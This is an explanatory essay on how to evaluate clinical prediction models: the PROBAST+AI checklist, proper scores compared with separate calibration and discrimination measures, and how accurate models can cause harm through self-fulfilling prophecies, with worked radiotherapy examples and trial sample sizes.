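*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for judging studies rather than a list of measures to report. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it. For two of these, an assessor must check whether researchers who rebalanced the training data then recalibrated the model, and whether they tested it on data that had not been rebalanced. Another question is whether the study assessed performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. The assessor makes an overall judgement, so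 one bad answer doesn't automatically condemn a study.

The heart-failure study tested its models on unaltered patient data but had not yet recalibrated them. The diabetes study did recalibrate its models, but it doesn't list any measure of net benefit among its metrics.

In their *Critique*, Flores and colleagues argue for proper scores, specifically the Brier and log scores, over accuracy and ranking measures, and for restricting them to plausible thresholds where possible. Van Calster and colleagues consider such scores sound but not essential, because they combine discrimination and calibration in a single number, and assessing the two separately is more informative.

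The disagreement is partly about what the measures are used for. The core set is better for a hospital that needs to know what is wrong with one model. A developer choosing among 50 candidates needs a ranking in which a miscalibrated model can't come first just because the threshold happened to favor it, and a proper score provides that. Van Calster and colleagues accept that overall scores are more convenient for comparing models. A report on a rare event can include both with little extra work, provided it also gives the base-rate forecaster's score for comparison.

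Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for most measures but not for net benefit. They argue that decision theory favours the option with the highest expected value, however uncertain that value is. That is a good rule for someone who must choose today, but a hospital that could wait for more data still needs to know how uncertain the estimate is, especially if it rests on 13 deaths.

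### When using a good model harms patients

All of these measures compare forecasts with outcomes, but once doctors act on a model, its forecasts affect those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

In one example, a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with terminal cancer wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

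Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. The model forecasts exactly these figures, so it is perfectly calibrated on past patients, and its AUROC is 0.60. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 50%. Without treatment, six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

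A calibration check after deployment would show that something had changed, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

Conversely, a helpful model can seem to deteriorate. Suppose a hospital treats the 200 patients in MODEL's top group and prevents 40 of their 50 events. The model still forecasts 25% for them, but only 5% have the event, and its AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.80. Someone monitoring only calibration and AUROC might withdraw the model, even though the treatment it guided prevented most of the events in this group.

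The proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody, and a threshold on the forecast now decides who gets treatment. In that setting, the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether the model helped, if one also knows the earlier policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Real hospitals are more complicated, and other things change while the model is being introduced.

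Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such trials have to be very large when the event is rare. If using a model cut the event rate from 1% to 0.8%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 35,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of a significant result. A trial that randomised doctors would usually need more.
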